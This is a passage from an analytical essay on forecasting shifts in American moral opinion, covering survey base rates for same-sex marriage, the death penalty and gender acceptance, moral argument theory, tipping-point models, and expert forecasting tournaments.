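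| Average | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Faster than 90% of attitudes | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Faster than 95% | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| Faster than 99% | 1.53 | 1.76 |

A typical attitude moves about 2.5 points in a decade, which an ordinary poll could easily miss. Support for abortion when a poor woman can't afford more children fell by 5 points between 1972 and 2016, close to the median change of 5.4 points among General Social Survey attitudes. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016, and its slope of 1.76 points a year is about seven times the median.

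### What the distribution hides

How fast opinion appears to have changed depends on when the data series begins. Rosenfeld's data on marijuana go back to the 1970s and include the fall in support during the 1980s, which lowers the average rate of change. There are no data on same-sex marriage before 1988. If the marijuana series also started in 1988, its rate of change would be slightly higher than that of same-sex marriage on the log odds scale, which Rosenfeld prefers.

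The way answers are coded can also affect which opinions appear to change fastest. Rosenfeld counted people who neither agreed nor disagreed with same-sex marriage as not approving. If he had dropped neutral answers from every question, several items on interracial marriage would have shown more change than same-sex marriage did. The choice of scale can change the ranking too. In percentage points, the 40 questions on race in the General Social Survey moved slightly more slowly than the average attitude (0.30 a year against 0.34), but in log odds they moved almost twice as fast. Log odds give more weight to changes near 0 or 100 percent, and opinion on many of the race questions was probably close to consensus. Percentage points are the better guide for forecasting the share of people who will hold an opinion.

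Some of the fastest recorded changes in opinion may partly reflect changes in survey wording. The election studies asked how people felt about "the women's liberation movement" until 1984 and about "the women's movement" from 1986. Rosenfeld warns that such rewording may be part of why attitudes seem to move faster in that series.

A slope fitted to the whole series also hides bursts and reversals. In 1963 the share of Americans naming civil rights or race as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 to 50 percent, and by 1965 it was below 20. That question is about priorities, but moral opinions also change quickly at times. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 20 points between 2008 and 2016, or 2.5 points a year, well above the slope for its whole series.

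Finally, a forecaster can't predict which way opinion will go from rates that show only the size of changes. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* suggests that liberal and conservative shifts are not equally likely in the United States. Of the variables it analyses, 62 percent were more liberal in recent birth cohorts than in the oldest, and only 5 percent were more conservative. Those are differences between cohorts, though, and opinion within cohorts can move the other way.

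### Three types of issue

A forecaster might do better by sorting issues into types and using the base rate for the relevant type. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021), Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue that American opinion follows one of three patterns, depending on whether an issue is partisan, nonpartisan or a cultural shift.

On partisan issues, such as taxes and health care, opinion moves against the party of the president. Political scientists call this the thermostatic model, after the way a thermostat turns down the heat when a room gets too warm. *Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, shows how this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose policy runs from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of the public wants policy to the left of 30,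 a third between 30 and 70, and a third to the right of 70. Under Democrats, only the first third says government should do more. When Republicans take over, the middle third joins them, and the share who want more rises from 33 to 67 percent.

A forecaster who extended that rise would be badly wrong once Democrats returned to the White House. For partisan issues, the model predicts swings around a stable average, so "no change" should be a good forecast over several decades.

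Nonpartisan issues, such as space travel and national parks, don't regularly divide the parties. Opinion on them may drift or stay flat, but it shouldn't depend on which party holds the presidency. In a cultural shift, people change their views and younger cohorts grow up with the new ones, so opinion keeps moving in one direction whichever party governs. The examples are opinions on equality for black Americans, women, and gay people.

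Coggins and colleagues tested the scheme on indices that combine answers to related survey questions. Opinion moved away from the president's party, on average, in 20 of 21 partisan series, though only about half of these results were statistically significant. It also did so in 4 of 10 nonpartisan series, but none of those results were significant. The three equality series rose by 0.35 points a year for race, 0.44 for women and 0.68 for gay rights. So 3 of the 34 series, or about 9 percent, were cultural shifts, although some of the series overlap.

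### Could anyone have known the type beforehand?

The scheme helps forecasters only if they can tell an issue's type before opinion on it changes. Coggins and colleagues admit that they "lack a formal mechanism" for assigning issues to types and relied partly on their own judgement. They say the test results didn't determine the assignments, but they made them after the three equality series had been rising for decades, when it was easy to see which issues belonged together.

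Gay rights would have been hard to classify in 1990. Americans had been growing more hostile to same-sex relations since 1973, and Rosenfeld notes that political leaders of both parties had been uniformly unfavourable. Under the scheme, gay rights would have looked like a nonpartisan issue, perhaps one on which opinion was drifting in a conservative direction.

A forecaster could easily have made the opposite mistake with abortion. In 1973 they could reasonably have grouped it with women's equality, support for which then rose for decades. Coggins and colleagues now classify abortion as a partisan issue, and their index of opinion on it stays between 60 and 70 percent liberal throughout. Within that range, *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* describes a conservative turn in the 1980s, a more liberal period in the 1990s, another conservative turn around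 2000, and a liberal drift that reached its highest point in 2022. Generations differed very little, so generational replacement would not have helped a forecaster.

How well a reference class works can also depend on the country. *Explaining Societal Shifts in Victim Blaming* cites British survey data in which acceptance of abortion has risen by 39 percent since 1983 and acceptance of homosexuality by 50 percent (both apparently meaning percentage points). A forecaster who put abortion and gay rights in the same class would have done fairly well in Britain but very badly in the United States.

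Support for same-sex marriage has fallen since 2023, which is also a problem for the scheme. Atkinson and colleagues expect cultural shifts to last, because there is "no reason to expect a reversal" when the presidency changes hands. The thermostatic model could explain a fall under Joe Biden, a Democrat, but it predicts a recovery under Donald Trump, and Gallup found further small declines in 2025 and 2026. The decline may be a pause in a long rise, or the issue may have changed type. A forecast for 2035 depends on which is true, and nobody can tell yet.

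### Three cases, three forecasts

Interracial marriage would have been the best reference case for same-sex marriage. In Gallup's polls, approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021, an average of 1.4 points a year, with no long reversal. Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* compares a 28-point rise in approval of interracial marriage among white Americans between 1978 and 1997 with a 27-point rise in support for same-sex marriage between 1996 and 2013. It concludes that attitudes to same-sex marriage changed no faster than one should have expected.

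That conclusion came after the fact, but we can reconstruct the forecast it implies. In 1996, 27 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage. If support had then grown as fast as approval of interracial marriage had earlier, by 28 points in 19 years, it would have reached 65 percent in 2022 and 71 percent in 2026. Actual support was 71 percent in 2022 and 65 percent in 2026, so the forecast would have been 6 points too low and then 6 points too high. That is very good for a forecast 26 to 30 years ahead. Rosenfeld's median rate would have given 33 percent for 2022.

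But a forecaster in 1996 had no strong reason to use interracial marriage rather than abortion as the comparison. Both were controversies about sex and family in which the Supreme Court had overruled the states. Using abortion would have given a forecast of about 27 percent for 2022.

The death penalty shows how a reference class of liberalising issues can mislead forecasters. In Gallup's polls, American support for executing murderers fell from 68 percent in 1953 to 42 percent in 1966, an average of 2 points a year. Britain had suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965, and American support for civil rights was growing, so abolition naturally seemed part of a general movement. When the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws in 1972, lawyers who had fought the case said that capital punishment in the United States was over.

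They were forecasting the law, and they were wrong within four years, when the Court upheld new statutes. A forecast of opinion that extended the trend from 1953 to 1966 would have failed even more clearly. It would have put support at 22 percent in 1976, when the actual figure was 66 percent, and by 1994 support was 80 percent. Crime had risen sharply in the meantime. A forecaster who used "responses to crime" as the reference class might at least have seen that support could recover, but only by also forecasting the rise in crime.

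The death penalty is also evidence that large, lasting changes in opinion aren't always liberal. Support rose for almost three decades under presidents of both parties, which doesn't fit the thermostatic model. A forecaster who builds the reference class of cultural shifts only from opinions on race, women and gay rights will have only cases that moved in a liberal direction, and so no basis for predicting a change like this one.

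Acceptance of changing one's gender is the most recent case. In 2014 a Time magazine cover story, "The Transgender Tipping Point", described transgender rights as America's next civil rights frontier. The comparison with gay rights was obvious, since the same organisations campaigned for both and the Supreme Court was about to rule on same-sex marriage. Like most such predictions, the cover didn't specify what share of the public would come to accept changing one's gender, or by what date.

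Gallup first asked whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable in 2021, so nobody can use its polls to score expectations for the years before that. Acceptance may have risen between 2014 and 2021. From 2021 the record is clear:

| Morally acceptable (%) | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 46 | 38 |
| Democrats | 67 | 60 |
| Independents | 48 | 42 |
| Republicans | 22 | 5 |

A forecaster in 2021 who used gay and lesbian relations as the reference case would have predicted a rise of about 1.5 points a year, the rate at which their moral acceptability had risen in Gallup's polls since 2001. That gives 53 percent for 2026, which is 15 points too high. A forecast of no change would have been 8 points too high.

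Treating the issue as partisan would have produced better forecasts at first. The parties were 45 points apart in 2021, and with a Democrat in the White House the thermostatic model correctly predicts a fall in acceptance. It also predicts a recovery after Trump took office in January 2025, but acceptance among Democrats and independents, which had been roughly stable, seems to have dropped in 2026. A wide gap between the parties isn't a reliable warning of a fall either, since they were also far apart on same-sex marriage during years when support was rising in both.

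### The chance of a 20-point rise in ten years

Suppose 30 percent of people now accept some practice, and we want to estimate the chance that 50 percent will accept it within ten years. Acceptance would have to rise by an average of 2 points a year, which is faster than the change in 99 percent of the attitudes in either of Rosenfeld's surveys. The broad reference class therefore gives an initial estimate of less than 1 percent, and the estimate should be lower still because some of the fast changes were falls.

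This estimate is a little too low, because the slope for a whole series averages fast decades with slower ones. A rough correction starts with the fastest-changing tenth of attitudes. If half of those were rising, and each rising one gained 20 points in one decade out of five, the chance that a given attitude gains 20 points in a given decade is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 percent. The one in five is a guess, but the chance stays small for any plausible value.

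For a reference class of equality issues, the forecaster could use the three indices that Coggins and colleagues built. The expected rise over ten years is ten times the yearly trend, or 6.8 points for gay rights. Multiplying the trend's standard error of 0.255 by the square root of the 32 yearly changes gives a typical deviation from the trend of 1.44 points in a single year. If the years are independent, multiplying that by the square root of 10 gives a typical deviation of 4.6 points over ten years.

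| Index | Expected rise in ten years | Typical deviation | Chance of 20 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.5 | 4.0 | under 0.1% |
| Women | 4.4 | 4.1 | under 0.1% |
| Gay rights | 6.8 | 4.6 | 0.2% |

This class makes a 20-point rise look even less likely than the broad one does. The forecast is about a single question, while an index averages many, including questions about government spending, on which opinion changes slowly. Allowing for uncertainty about the trend raises the figure for gay rights only to about 0.6 percent.

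The estimate is very different for single questions. Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 17 points a decade between 1988 and 2016, and approval of interracial marriage among white Americans rose by about 15 between 1978 and 1997. Coggins and colleagues also analyse two questions from the election studies. Among people born in the same years, the share who did not think civil rights leaders were pushing too fast rose by 13 points a decade, and the share who fully endorsed an equal role for women rose by 6. If generational replacement added another 5 points to each, as it roughly did for same-sex relations, the average rise across the four questions is 15 points a decade. If the standard deviation across decades is 6 points, which is another guess, the chance of a rise of at least 20 points in a decade is about one in five.

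So the estimated chance can be well under 1 percent or 20 percent, depending on which measure of "equality issues" is used. The higher figure uses the right kind of quantity, the share of people giving a particular answer to one question, but its four questions are famous partly because opinion on them moved so far. Abortion and changing one's gender arguably belong in the class by subject. Adding them, with recorded falls of about 1 point a decade for abortion and 16 for changing one's gender, cuts the average change from 15 points a decade to 7.

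It is better to admit that the type is unknown and weight the two answers. If $p$ is the chance that the new issue will turn out to be a cultural shift toward acceptance, then:

$$\text{chance of a 20-point rise} = p \times 20\% + (1 - p) \times 1\%$$

If $p$ is 9 percent, the share of cultural shifts among the 34 series, the answer is about 3 percent. A forecaster who thinks the new issue closely resembles same-sex marriage might set $p$ at 50 percent, which gives 10 to 11 percent. That forecaster should still expect acceptance to be below 50 percent after ten years.

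## Theories that predict speed or direction: moral arguments, tipping points and personal contact

The estimated chance that a new issue gains 20 points in ten years was about 3 percent or about 10 percent, depending on how likely the issue was to become a cultural shift. A forecaster can't judge that likelihood from past cases alone. A theory of why opinions change might help, if it relies on something the forecaster can measure before opinion moves.

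### Which side has the better arguments

Moral argument theory, developed by researchers in Sweden, has the best testing record. It assumes that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity matter mainly to conservatives. If people occasionally change their minds after hearing an argument that matters to them, the side with better arguments about harm, fairness and liberty should slowly gain support.

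*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) describes how to measure which side that is. Participants answer a moral question yes or no. They then go through a list of general arguments and tick those that could justify their own answer and those that people on the other side would use. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers subtract the share who ticked it for "no" from the share who ticked it for "yes". The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes", which ranges from −1 to 1.

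In an invented example, 60 percent of participants think an argument about rights supports accepting a practice and 10 percent think it supports rejecting it, a difference of 0.5. For an argument about freedom, the figures are 50 and 20 percent (0.3), and for one about suffering, they are 20 and 40 percent (−0.2). The average difference is 0.2, so acceptance has a modest advantage.

People who agree with an opinion and people who disagree with it give nearly the same ratings. If they didn't, the measure would only record which side was already popular. On same-sex marriage, supporters tend to argue from fairness and opponents from authority and purity, which gives supporters a large advantage. Strimling expected slower change on euthanasia because there are strong arguments on both sides, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*.

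### From individual switches to a trend

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model behind the theory. The model has two kinds of people, liberals and conservatives, who occasionally hear an argument for someone else's opinion. Conservatives are equally easy to sway in either direction. Liberals are just as easy to sway toward the side with the advantage, but harder to sway away from it.

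Suppose there are 500 liberals and 500 conservatives, and 40 percent of each group accept a practice. Each person hears one argument a year from a random person, and an argument for the other side normally sways one listener in ten. Of the 600 people who reject the practice, 240 hear an argument for it, and 24 switch. Of the 400 who accept it, 240 hear an argument against it, half of them liberals and half conservatives. Twelve of the conservatives switch. If the advantage is 0.5, liberals are half as likely to be swayed, so 6 of them switch. The practice gains 24 supporters and loses 18, so acceptance rises by 0.6 percentage points in the year. With no advantage, the practice would also lose 24 supporters, and acceptance would stay at 40 percent.

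Earlier experiments on whether liberals and conservatives respond this way had mixed results. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues, and their results support the assumption.

Nobody knows how often people hear such arguments or how often they are swayed, so the actual forecasts skip this step. Strimling and colleagues take many opinions with known trends, fit a straight line relating each trend to its argument advantage, and use the line to turn any advantage into a forecast:

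$$\text{future log odds} = \text{current log odds} + (\alpha + \beta \times \text{argument advantage}) \times \text{time}$$

The odds are the share who hold the opinion divided by the share who don't. Since $\alpha$ was almost exactly zero, the ratings of arguments determine the direction of the forecast, and $\beta$, which comes from past trends, sets the general speed of change.

### Forecasts scored against the General Social Survey

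The theory fits past American trends well. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support across 35 moral policies. But participants rated the arguments after most of the change had happened. By the late 2010s, Americans had heard people defend same-sex marriage on grounds of fairness for two decades. In 1985, during the AIDS epidemic, many might have selected harm as an argument against gay relationships. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

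In the 2022 paper, the researchers tested the theory as a forecasting method twice. In the first test, they forecast 63 opinions in the 2018 General Social Survey as if from an earlier year. In the second, they registered forecasts of 102 opinions before the next survey came out. The table gives typical errors in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

| Data up to | Forecast for | Argument advantage | Trend line | No change |
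|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2012 | 2018 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2014 | 2018 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 2016 | 2018 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

Only the last row is a real forecast, because the others use ratings of arguments that nobody had collected in 2010 or 2012. The new survey included 60 of the 102 opinions. The theory's predictions were more accurate than assuming no change, by only about a quarter of a point but by more than chance would explain. They were as accurate as the trend line's. The theory predicted the direction correctly for 68 percent of the opinions, compared with 60 percent for the trend line.

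The survey was hard for any method to forecast because the pandemic had delayed it by a year and moved it from face-to-face interviews to the web, and the response rate had fallen from 60 to 17 percent. The theory did very well on homosexuality, with a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for a forecast of no change. It did worst on free speech for people who want the military to run the country, where it missed by 12.7 points and the no-change forecast missed by 11.3. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 changed those answers.

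When they dropped 14 opinions connected with that attack or with the protests after the murder of George Floyd, the theory got 76 percent of directions right and beat the trend line. They say they ran this analysis after seeing the results. It is a fair way to look for the cause of the errors, but the original score is the right one for judging forecasts, because a forecaster can't exclude events that haven't happened yet.

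The theory is attractive because it needs no past data, so it can produce a forecast for a question that nobody has asked before. The 2021 result is little help in judging such forecasts, because only five of the 102 opinions lacked enough past data for a trend line.

### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

If the same arguments favour the same side everywhere, opinions should move in similar ways in different countries. In *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues* (2022), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested this on the United States and Britain. They found almost the same pattern of change in both countries across 27 issues. For example, acceptance of homosexuality rose fast in both, and acceptance of sex before marriage rose more slowly. Abortion seems to fit less well, because acceptance of it has risen much further in British surveys than in American ones.

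The 2025 study covered 33 issues and 94 societies. American and Greek participants rated the arguments and agreed almost perfectly on which side had the advantage. Across all the issues, this advantage had a correlation of 0.63 with the worldwide change in opinion. The relationship was again tested on past change, although the researchers had registered a narrower version of the test beforehand.

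The study's published estimates can be used to count how often the theory got the direction right. On 19 issues, one side had an advantage of at least 0.2. Opinion moved toward that side on 15 of them, away from it on three, and stayed flat on one. On the 14 issues with smaller advantages, opinion moved the predicted way on only four and the other way on eight. On this evidence, the theory helps predict direction only when one side's arguments have a large advantage.

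The theory's clearest wrong prediction was about whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. The argument advantage was 0.47, about the same as for unmarried couples living together, but support fell. Strimling and colleagues think the growing number of migrants may be responsible, since the theory doesn't account for changes in the circumstances people are judging. The same problem arises when a survey question about the Vietnam War stays the same while the war changes.

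Acceptance of homosexuality changed more than any other opinion in the study, with its odds rising by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, an opinion held by 30 percent of people today would reach 45 percent in ten years, still less than a 20-point rise.

### An average that cannot fall

The recent decline in acceptance of gay relationships is a harder test, because the theory was based on the long rise in acceptance that preceded it. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) write in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* that the theory was meant to explain why moral opinion tends to become more liberal.

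Adding up all the switches in the 2025 paper's equations gives the change in the national average at each step:

$$\text{change} = d \times s \times a \times q \times L \times (1 - M)$$

Here $d$ is the chance of hearing an argument, $s$ the chance that it sways the listener, $a$ the argument advantage and $q$ the share of the population that is liberal. $L$ is the share of liberals who hold the favoured opinion, and $M$ is the share of the whole population who hold it. The example above gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.6 points. None of these numbers can be negative, so the average can never fall in the model. When liberals and conservatives start from the same level, the average begins to rise along an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. This is the same curve that overshot Gallup's 2026 figure by 12 points.

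The model also predicts that conservatives will move toward liberals whenever conservatives are the less accepting group. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024) describe a similar pattern in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*. In their account, both sides move in the liberal direction but conservatives move later, so the gap first widens and then narrows. Gallup has since found Republicans moving the other way on gay or lesbian relations. The share who call them morally acceptable fell 21 points between 2022 and 2026, to 35 percent, while the share of Democrats hardly changed and stood at 81 percent. The gap between the parties grew from about 25 points to 46.

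Some of this could be sorting, if accepting people left the Republican party, but sorting can't explain a fall in the national average. A better defence of the theory is that events move opinion temporarily, while arguments determine its direction in the long run. Support for legal marijuana did recover after its collapse in the 1980s, but that took decades. Strimling and colleagues published forecasts running to 2030, so this defence can eventually be tested fairly. But the theory didn't predict the reversal, and it couldn't have in its present form.

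### One person's threshold

A tipping point is a level of support beyond which social pressure starts to favour the new view and opinion changes faster. Tipping point theories are meant to explain why opinion can stay still for years and then move suddenly, which the moral argument theory doesn't address.

Suppose ten people all privately accept some practice but differ in how many others must say so before they will. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person speaks, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. A private poll would find 100 percent acceptance in both groups, and the average number of others needed differs by only 0.1, but all ten people speak in one group and only one does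 in the other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point in 1978 with a crowd of a hundred.

The economist Timur Kuran applied this reasoning to the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, which surprised almost everyone. He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social pressure. To predict when a cascade will start, a forecaster would need to know what people privately think and how many others must speak out before each of them will. People who hide their views from neighbours may hide them from pollsters too, and may not know their own threshold in advance. Kuran concluded that the timing of such changes is unpredictable in principle, even though they look inevitable afterwards.

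Preference falsification seems a poor explanation for the rise in support for same-sex marriage. Polls in 2008 and 2009 seem to have overstated that support, so any people hiding their views were probably opponents. The theory could equally explain the recent fall in support among Republicans, as opponents no longer feeling the need to hide their views. Being able to explain both a rise and a fall is a weakness in a forecasting method.

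### Tipping points in the laboratory

VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* explains that past cases of sudden change don't allow researchers to identify which models can predict tipping. Laboratory groups are better for testing such models because the experimenter controls the pressures.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, had groups of people settle on a convention by interacting with one another. Some members were working for the researchers and then pushed for a different convention. The researchers varied the share of these confederates from group to group. Once confederates made up about a quarter of the group, they consistently overturned the established convention. Atlas of Science's account for general readers, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, attributes a much higher threshold,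 51 percent, to standard economic theory.

The 25 percent figure doesn't carry over to surveys. The participants had no moral stake in the convention, and the confederates were more committed than most people who tick "acceptable" in a poll. American opinion on sexual relations between adults of the same sex shows the difficulty of applying the figure to polls. The table uses the raw counts on the General Social Survey's *homosex* page and leaves out people who gave no opinion.

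| Period | "Not wrong at all" (%) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 12 to 16 | 1.0 |
| 1991–1996 | 16 to 28 | 2.4 |
| 1996–2006 | 28 to 33 | 0.5 |
| 2006–2018 | 33 to 57 | 2.0 |
| 2018–2022 | 57 to 61 | 1.2 |

Acceptance rose fastest before it reached 25 percent, then rose very slowly for the next ten years. A forecaster who expected a cascade in 1996 would not have seen one until about 2006.

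*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a threshold model more directly. In the experiment, people's preferences gradually shifted away from an established norm, and each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the cost of being out of step with others. In 96 percent of cases, the model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm. This suggests that the threshold model is roughly right about how people behave. But the experimenters knew the benefits and costs, which Kuran thought a forecaster outside the laboratory could never know.

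In 2017, Ronald Inglehart, Eduard Ponarin and Ronald C. Inglehart proposed a version that applies to survey data. They argued that norms about sex and gender change slowly, through generational replacement, until the new norm is common enough that conformity favours it, and then change quickly. The surge after 2006 fits this theory, but the surge after 1991 doesn't, because only about one American in six gave the accepting answer then and conformity still favoured the other side. The recent decline doesn't fit either. In 2022 a clear majority of Americans and 55 percent of Republicans supported same-sex marriage, so pressure to conform should have protected the new norm even among Republicans.

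### Knowing gay people, and following leaders

Something other than majority pressure must have started the rise of the early 1990s. Rosenfeld dates the turn to 1992 and suggests two possible causes. More Americans knew someone gay, and Bill Clinton openly sought gay votes in that year's presidential campaign.

Personal contact can predict the direction of change and put a rough limit on its speed. Suppose, using invented figures, that knowing a gay person raises support by 20 points, and that the share of people who know one rises from 40 to 80 percent over 20 years. National support then rises by 0.4 × 20, or 8 points, which is 0.4 a year. This suggests that contact alone, like generational replacement, is unlikely to produce the 1.7 points a year that Gallup recorded between 1996 and 2022. Contact is partly a result of acceptance, because gay people are more likely to come out to friends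 and relatives who they expect will take it well. A simple comparison of people who do and don't know someone gay will therefore exaggerate the effect of contact.

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out which came first. Hye-Yon Lee and Diana Mutz tested rival explanations for the growth in support for same-sex marriage on a panel of Americans interviewed between 2008 and 2016. The panel can help explain the later rise in support, but it began 16 years after opinion turned, so it can't settle what caused the turn.

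The timing of the Clinton campaign fits well. By the same raw counts, acceptance of same-sex relations rose from 16 percent in 1991 to 22 percent in 1993, a jump larger than sampling error can easily explain. One well-timed event is weak evidence, though, and President Obama's endorsement of same-sex marriage in May 2012 fits less well. Acceptance of same-sex relations rose 4.6 points between the 2012 and 2014 surveys, hardly more than the 4.3 points between 2008 and 2010. The first national politician to take a side may matter more than later ones, or the timing in 1992 may have been a coincidence.

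Leaders may matter in the other direction too. Gallup notes that the recent decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and a cue from leaders would explain why Republicans changed so much more than Democrats. To use this for forecasting, someone in 2021 would have had to predict what Republican politicians would say in 2025, which may be no easier than predicting what their voters would think.

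### What a forecaster could know in advance

| Theory | What the forecaster must measure | Direction | Speed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral arguments | How people rate each side's arguments | Usually, if the advantage is large | Roughly, from past trends | No |
| Tipping points | Private views and each person's threshold | Only if private views are known | No | Only in the laboratory |
| Contact | Its effect, and how fast it is spreading | Yes | A rough upper limit | No |
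| Leaders' cues | What leaders are about to say | Once leaders have moved | No | Once leaders have moved |

Only the moral argument theory uses a measurement that a forecaster could easily make today on a new issue. In the worldwide estimates, 19 issues had an argument advantage of at least 0.2. Six of them changed quickly, by 0.3 or more in log odds per decade (about 7 percentage points for an opinion near 50 percent), and all six moved toward the side with the advantage. Of the 14 issues with smaller advantages, only one changed that fast.

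If a forecaster used those two shares as the chance that a new issue will be a cultural shift, an issue with a large argument advantage would have about a 7 percent chance of a 20-point rise in ten years, and an issue without one would have about a 2 percent chance. The gap would probably be smaller if people had rated the arguments before opinion moved.

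## The judgement of experts, the public and language models

Most people who predict moral change weigh what they know about a society, without using a formula, and arrive at a figure or, more often, a vague expectation. The scholars who doubted that Americans would soon accept same-sex marriage gave no figures, so their predictions cannot be scored. In 2020 a large group of social scientists did give numerical forecasts, though on somewhat different subjects.

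### Two forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Collaborative gave teams of researchers 39 months of American data, up to March 2020, on twelve series and asked them to forecast any of these for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Halfway through, the organisers showed the teams how they were doing, released the new data and held a second tournament for the remaining six months. In the second tournament, 120 teams made 546 forecasts. The organisers also paid 802 members of the public to forecast the first tournament's series from the same data.

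Three of the series tracked well-being through the language of Twitter posts. Two tracked support for the main parties in polls about voting for Congress, and one tracked polarization, measured as the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president. The other six tracked bias among volunteers on the Project Implicit website. These covered explicit bias, which people report themselves, for instance by rating how warmly they feel toward white and Black Americans, and implicit bias, which researchers infer from reaction times, for instance if people pair men with careers faster than they pair women with careers.

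The table shows where the social scientists were significantly more accurate than all three naive benchmarks (the past average, a random walk and a straight line).

| Series | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Gender–career bias, explicit | Yes | No |
| Gender–career bias, implicit | No | Yes |
| Bias against African Americans, explicit and implicit | No | Yes |
| Bias against Asian Americans, explicit and implicit | No | Yes |
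| Support for Democrats and for Republicans | No | No |
| Polarization | No | No |
| Life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion | No | No |

That is one series out of twelve in the first tournament and five in the second. On polarization in the second tournament, the straight line's error was about half of theirs.

Beating all three benchmarks is a strict test, because nobody in 2020 could have known which of them would do best. The average of the three is probably a fairer comparison for someone deciding whether to consult an expert. The social scientists beat that average in three series and then in seven, which is still not impressive.

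The experts also did no better overall than the public. They were significantly more accurate on four series (life satisfaction, polarization and both kinds of gender–career bias), but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

Bias against African Americans is one of the series closest to moral opinion. In the first tournament, forecasters overestimated it. The murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed came just as the tournament was starting, and the Collaborative tentatively suggests that they changed racial attitudes. By the second tournament the change was visible in the data, and the forecasts were much better. Some of that success was easy, because the forecasts were compared with an average of data going back to 2017, which can't adjust to a sudden drop.

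### What went with accuracy

In the first tournament, 42 percent of the forecasts relied on intuition or theory alone, and these were no more accurate than the public's. Forecasts that used past data were more accurate than the public's, and ignoring the data did not work better in any series. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones.

Teams also did better if a member had published research on the subject or had entered forecasting tournaments before. Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to accuracy. These findings are a reason for caution about experts in the news, because psychologists who predicted the pandemic's social effects in the media were often speaking outside their own field, according to PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change*.

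But these differences were small. Leaving aside that some series were harder than others, everything the Collaborative recorded about teams and methods explained about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. Choosing an expert by publications and experience would therefore help only a little.

In the first tournament, forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the last six, with average scaled errors of 3.2 and 2.6, although forecasts usually get worse as the horizon lengthens. Many series jumped when the pandemic began and then drifted back toward their old levels. Most forecasters had stayed close to the latest figures they had, so they missed the jump but were more accurate once it had mostly reversed.

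New data made the forecasts more accurate. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average scaled error for the six months from November 2020 was 2.5 for forecasts made in May and 2.0 for those made in the autumn. But teams that revised an earlier forecast did no better than teams that had just joined, so seeing their own mistakes doesn't seem to have improved their forecasts beyond what the new data did.

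### Why a one-year contest says little about decades

None of the twelve series measures whether people think something is right or permissible. The bias series come closest, but someone can feel less warmly toward a group and still believe its members deserve equal rights.

The short forecast horizon is a bigger problem. A typical attitude moves by only about a quarter of a point a year, so over twelve months a forecast of no change would be almost impossible to beat on most moral questions. Even an expert who understood generational replacement perfectly would have no chance to show it. Over twenty years, the same knowledge could make a forecast several points more accurate.

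The pandemic also made forecasting harder, and the Collaborative acknowledges that social scientists might do better in ordinary times, though the naive benchmarks probably would too. The tournaments are good evidence that experts seldom foresee shocks or how long their effects will last, but weak evidence about whether experts can forecast slow changes in moral opinion.

### Mistaken pictures of the past

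Forecasters who rely on judgement start from their beliefs about how opinion has changed so far. Mastroianni and Dana found that such beliefs are often wrong. In their first study, 943 Americans each estimated how opinion had changed on 20 of the 51 survey questions. The average estimate overstated the change on 29 questions, understated it on 10, got the direction wrong on 10 and was about right on two.

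Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. According to *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Mastroianni's informal account of the research, they began by asking 150 other people to name topics on which American opinion had changed. This favours topics on which people imagine a large change, whether or not one occurred.

Mistakes about the direction of change would mislead a forecaster most. People thought the share of Americans who wanted to limit immigration had risen from about 42 to 56 percent, when it had fallen from 42 to 35. A forecaster who expected the same change again would predict 70 percent from the imagined trend and 28 percent from the real one.

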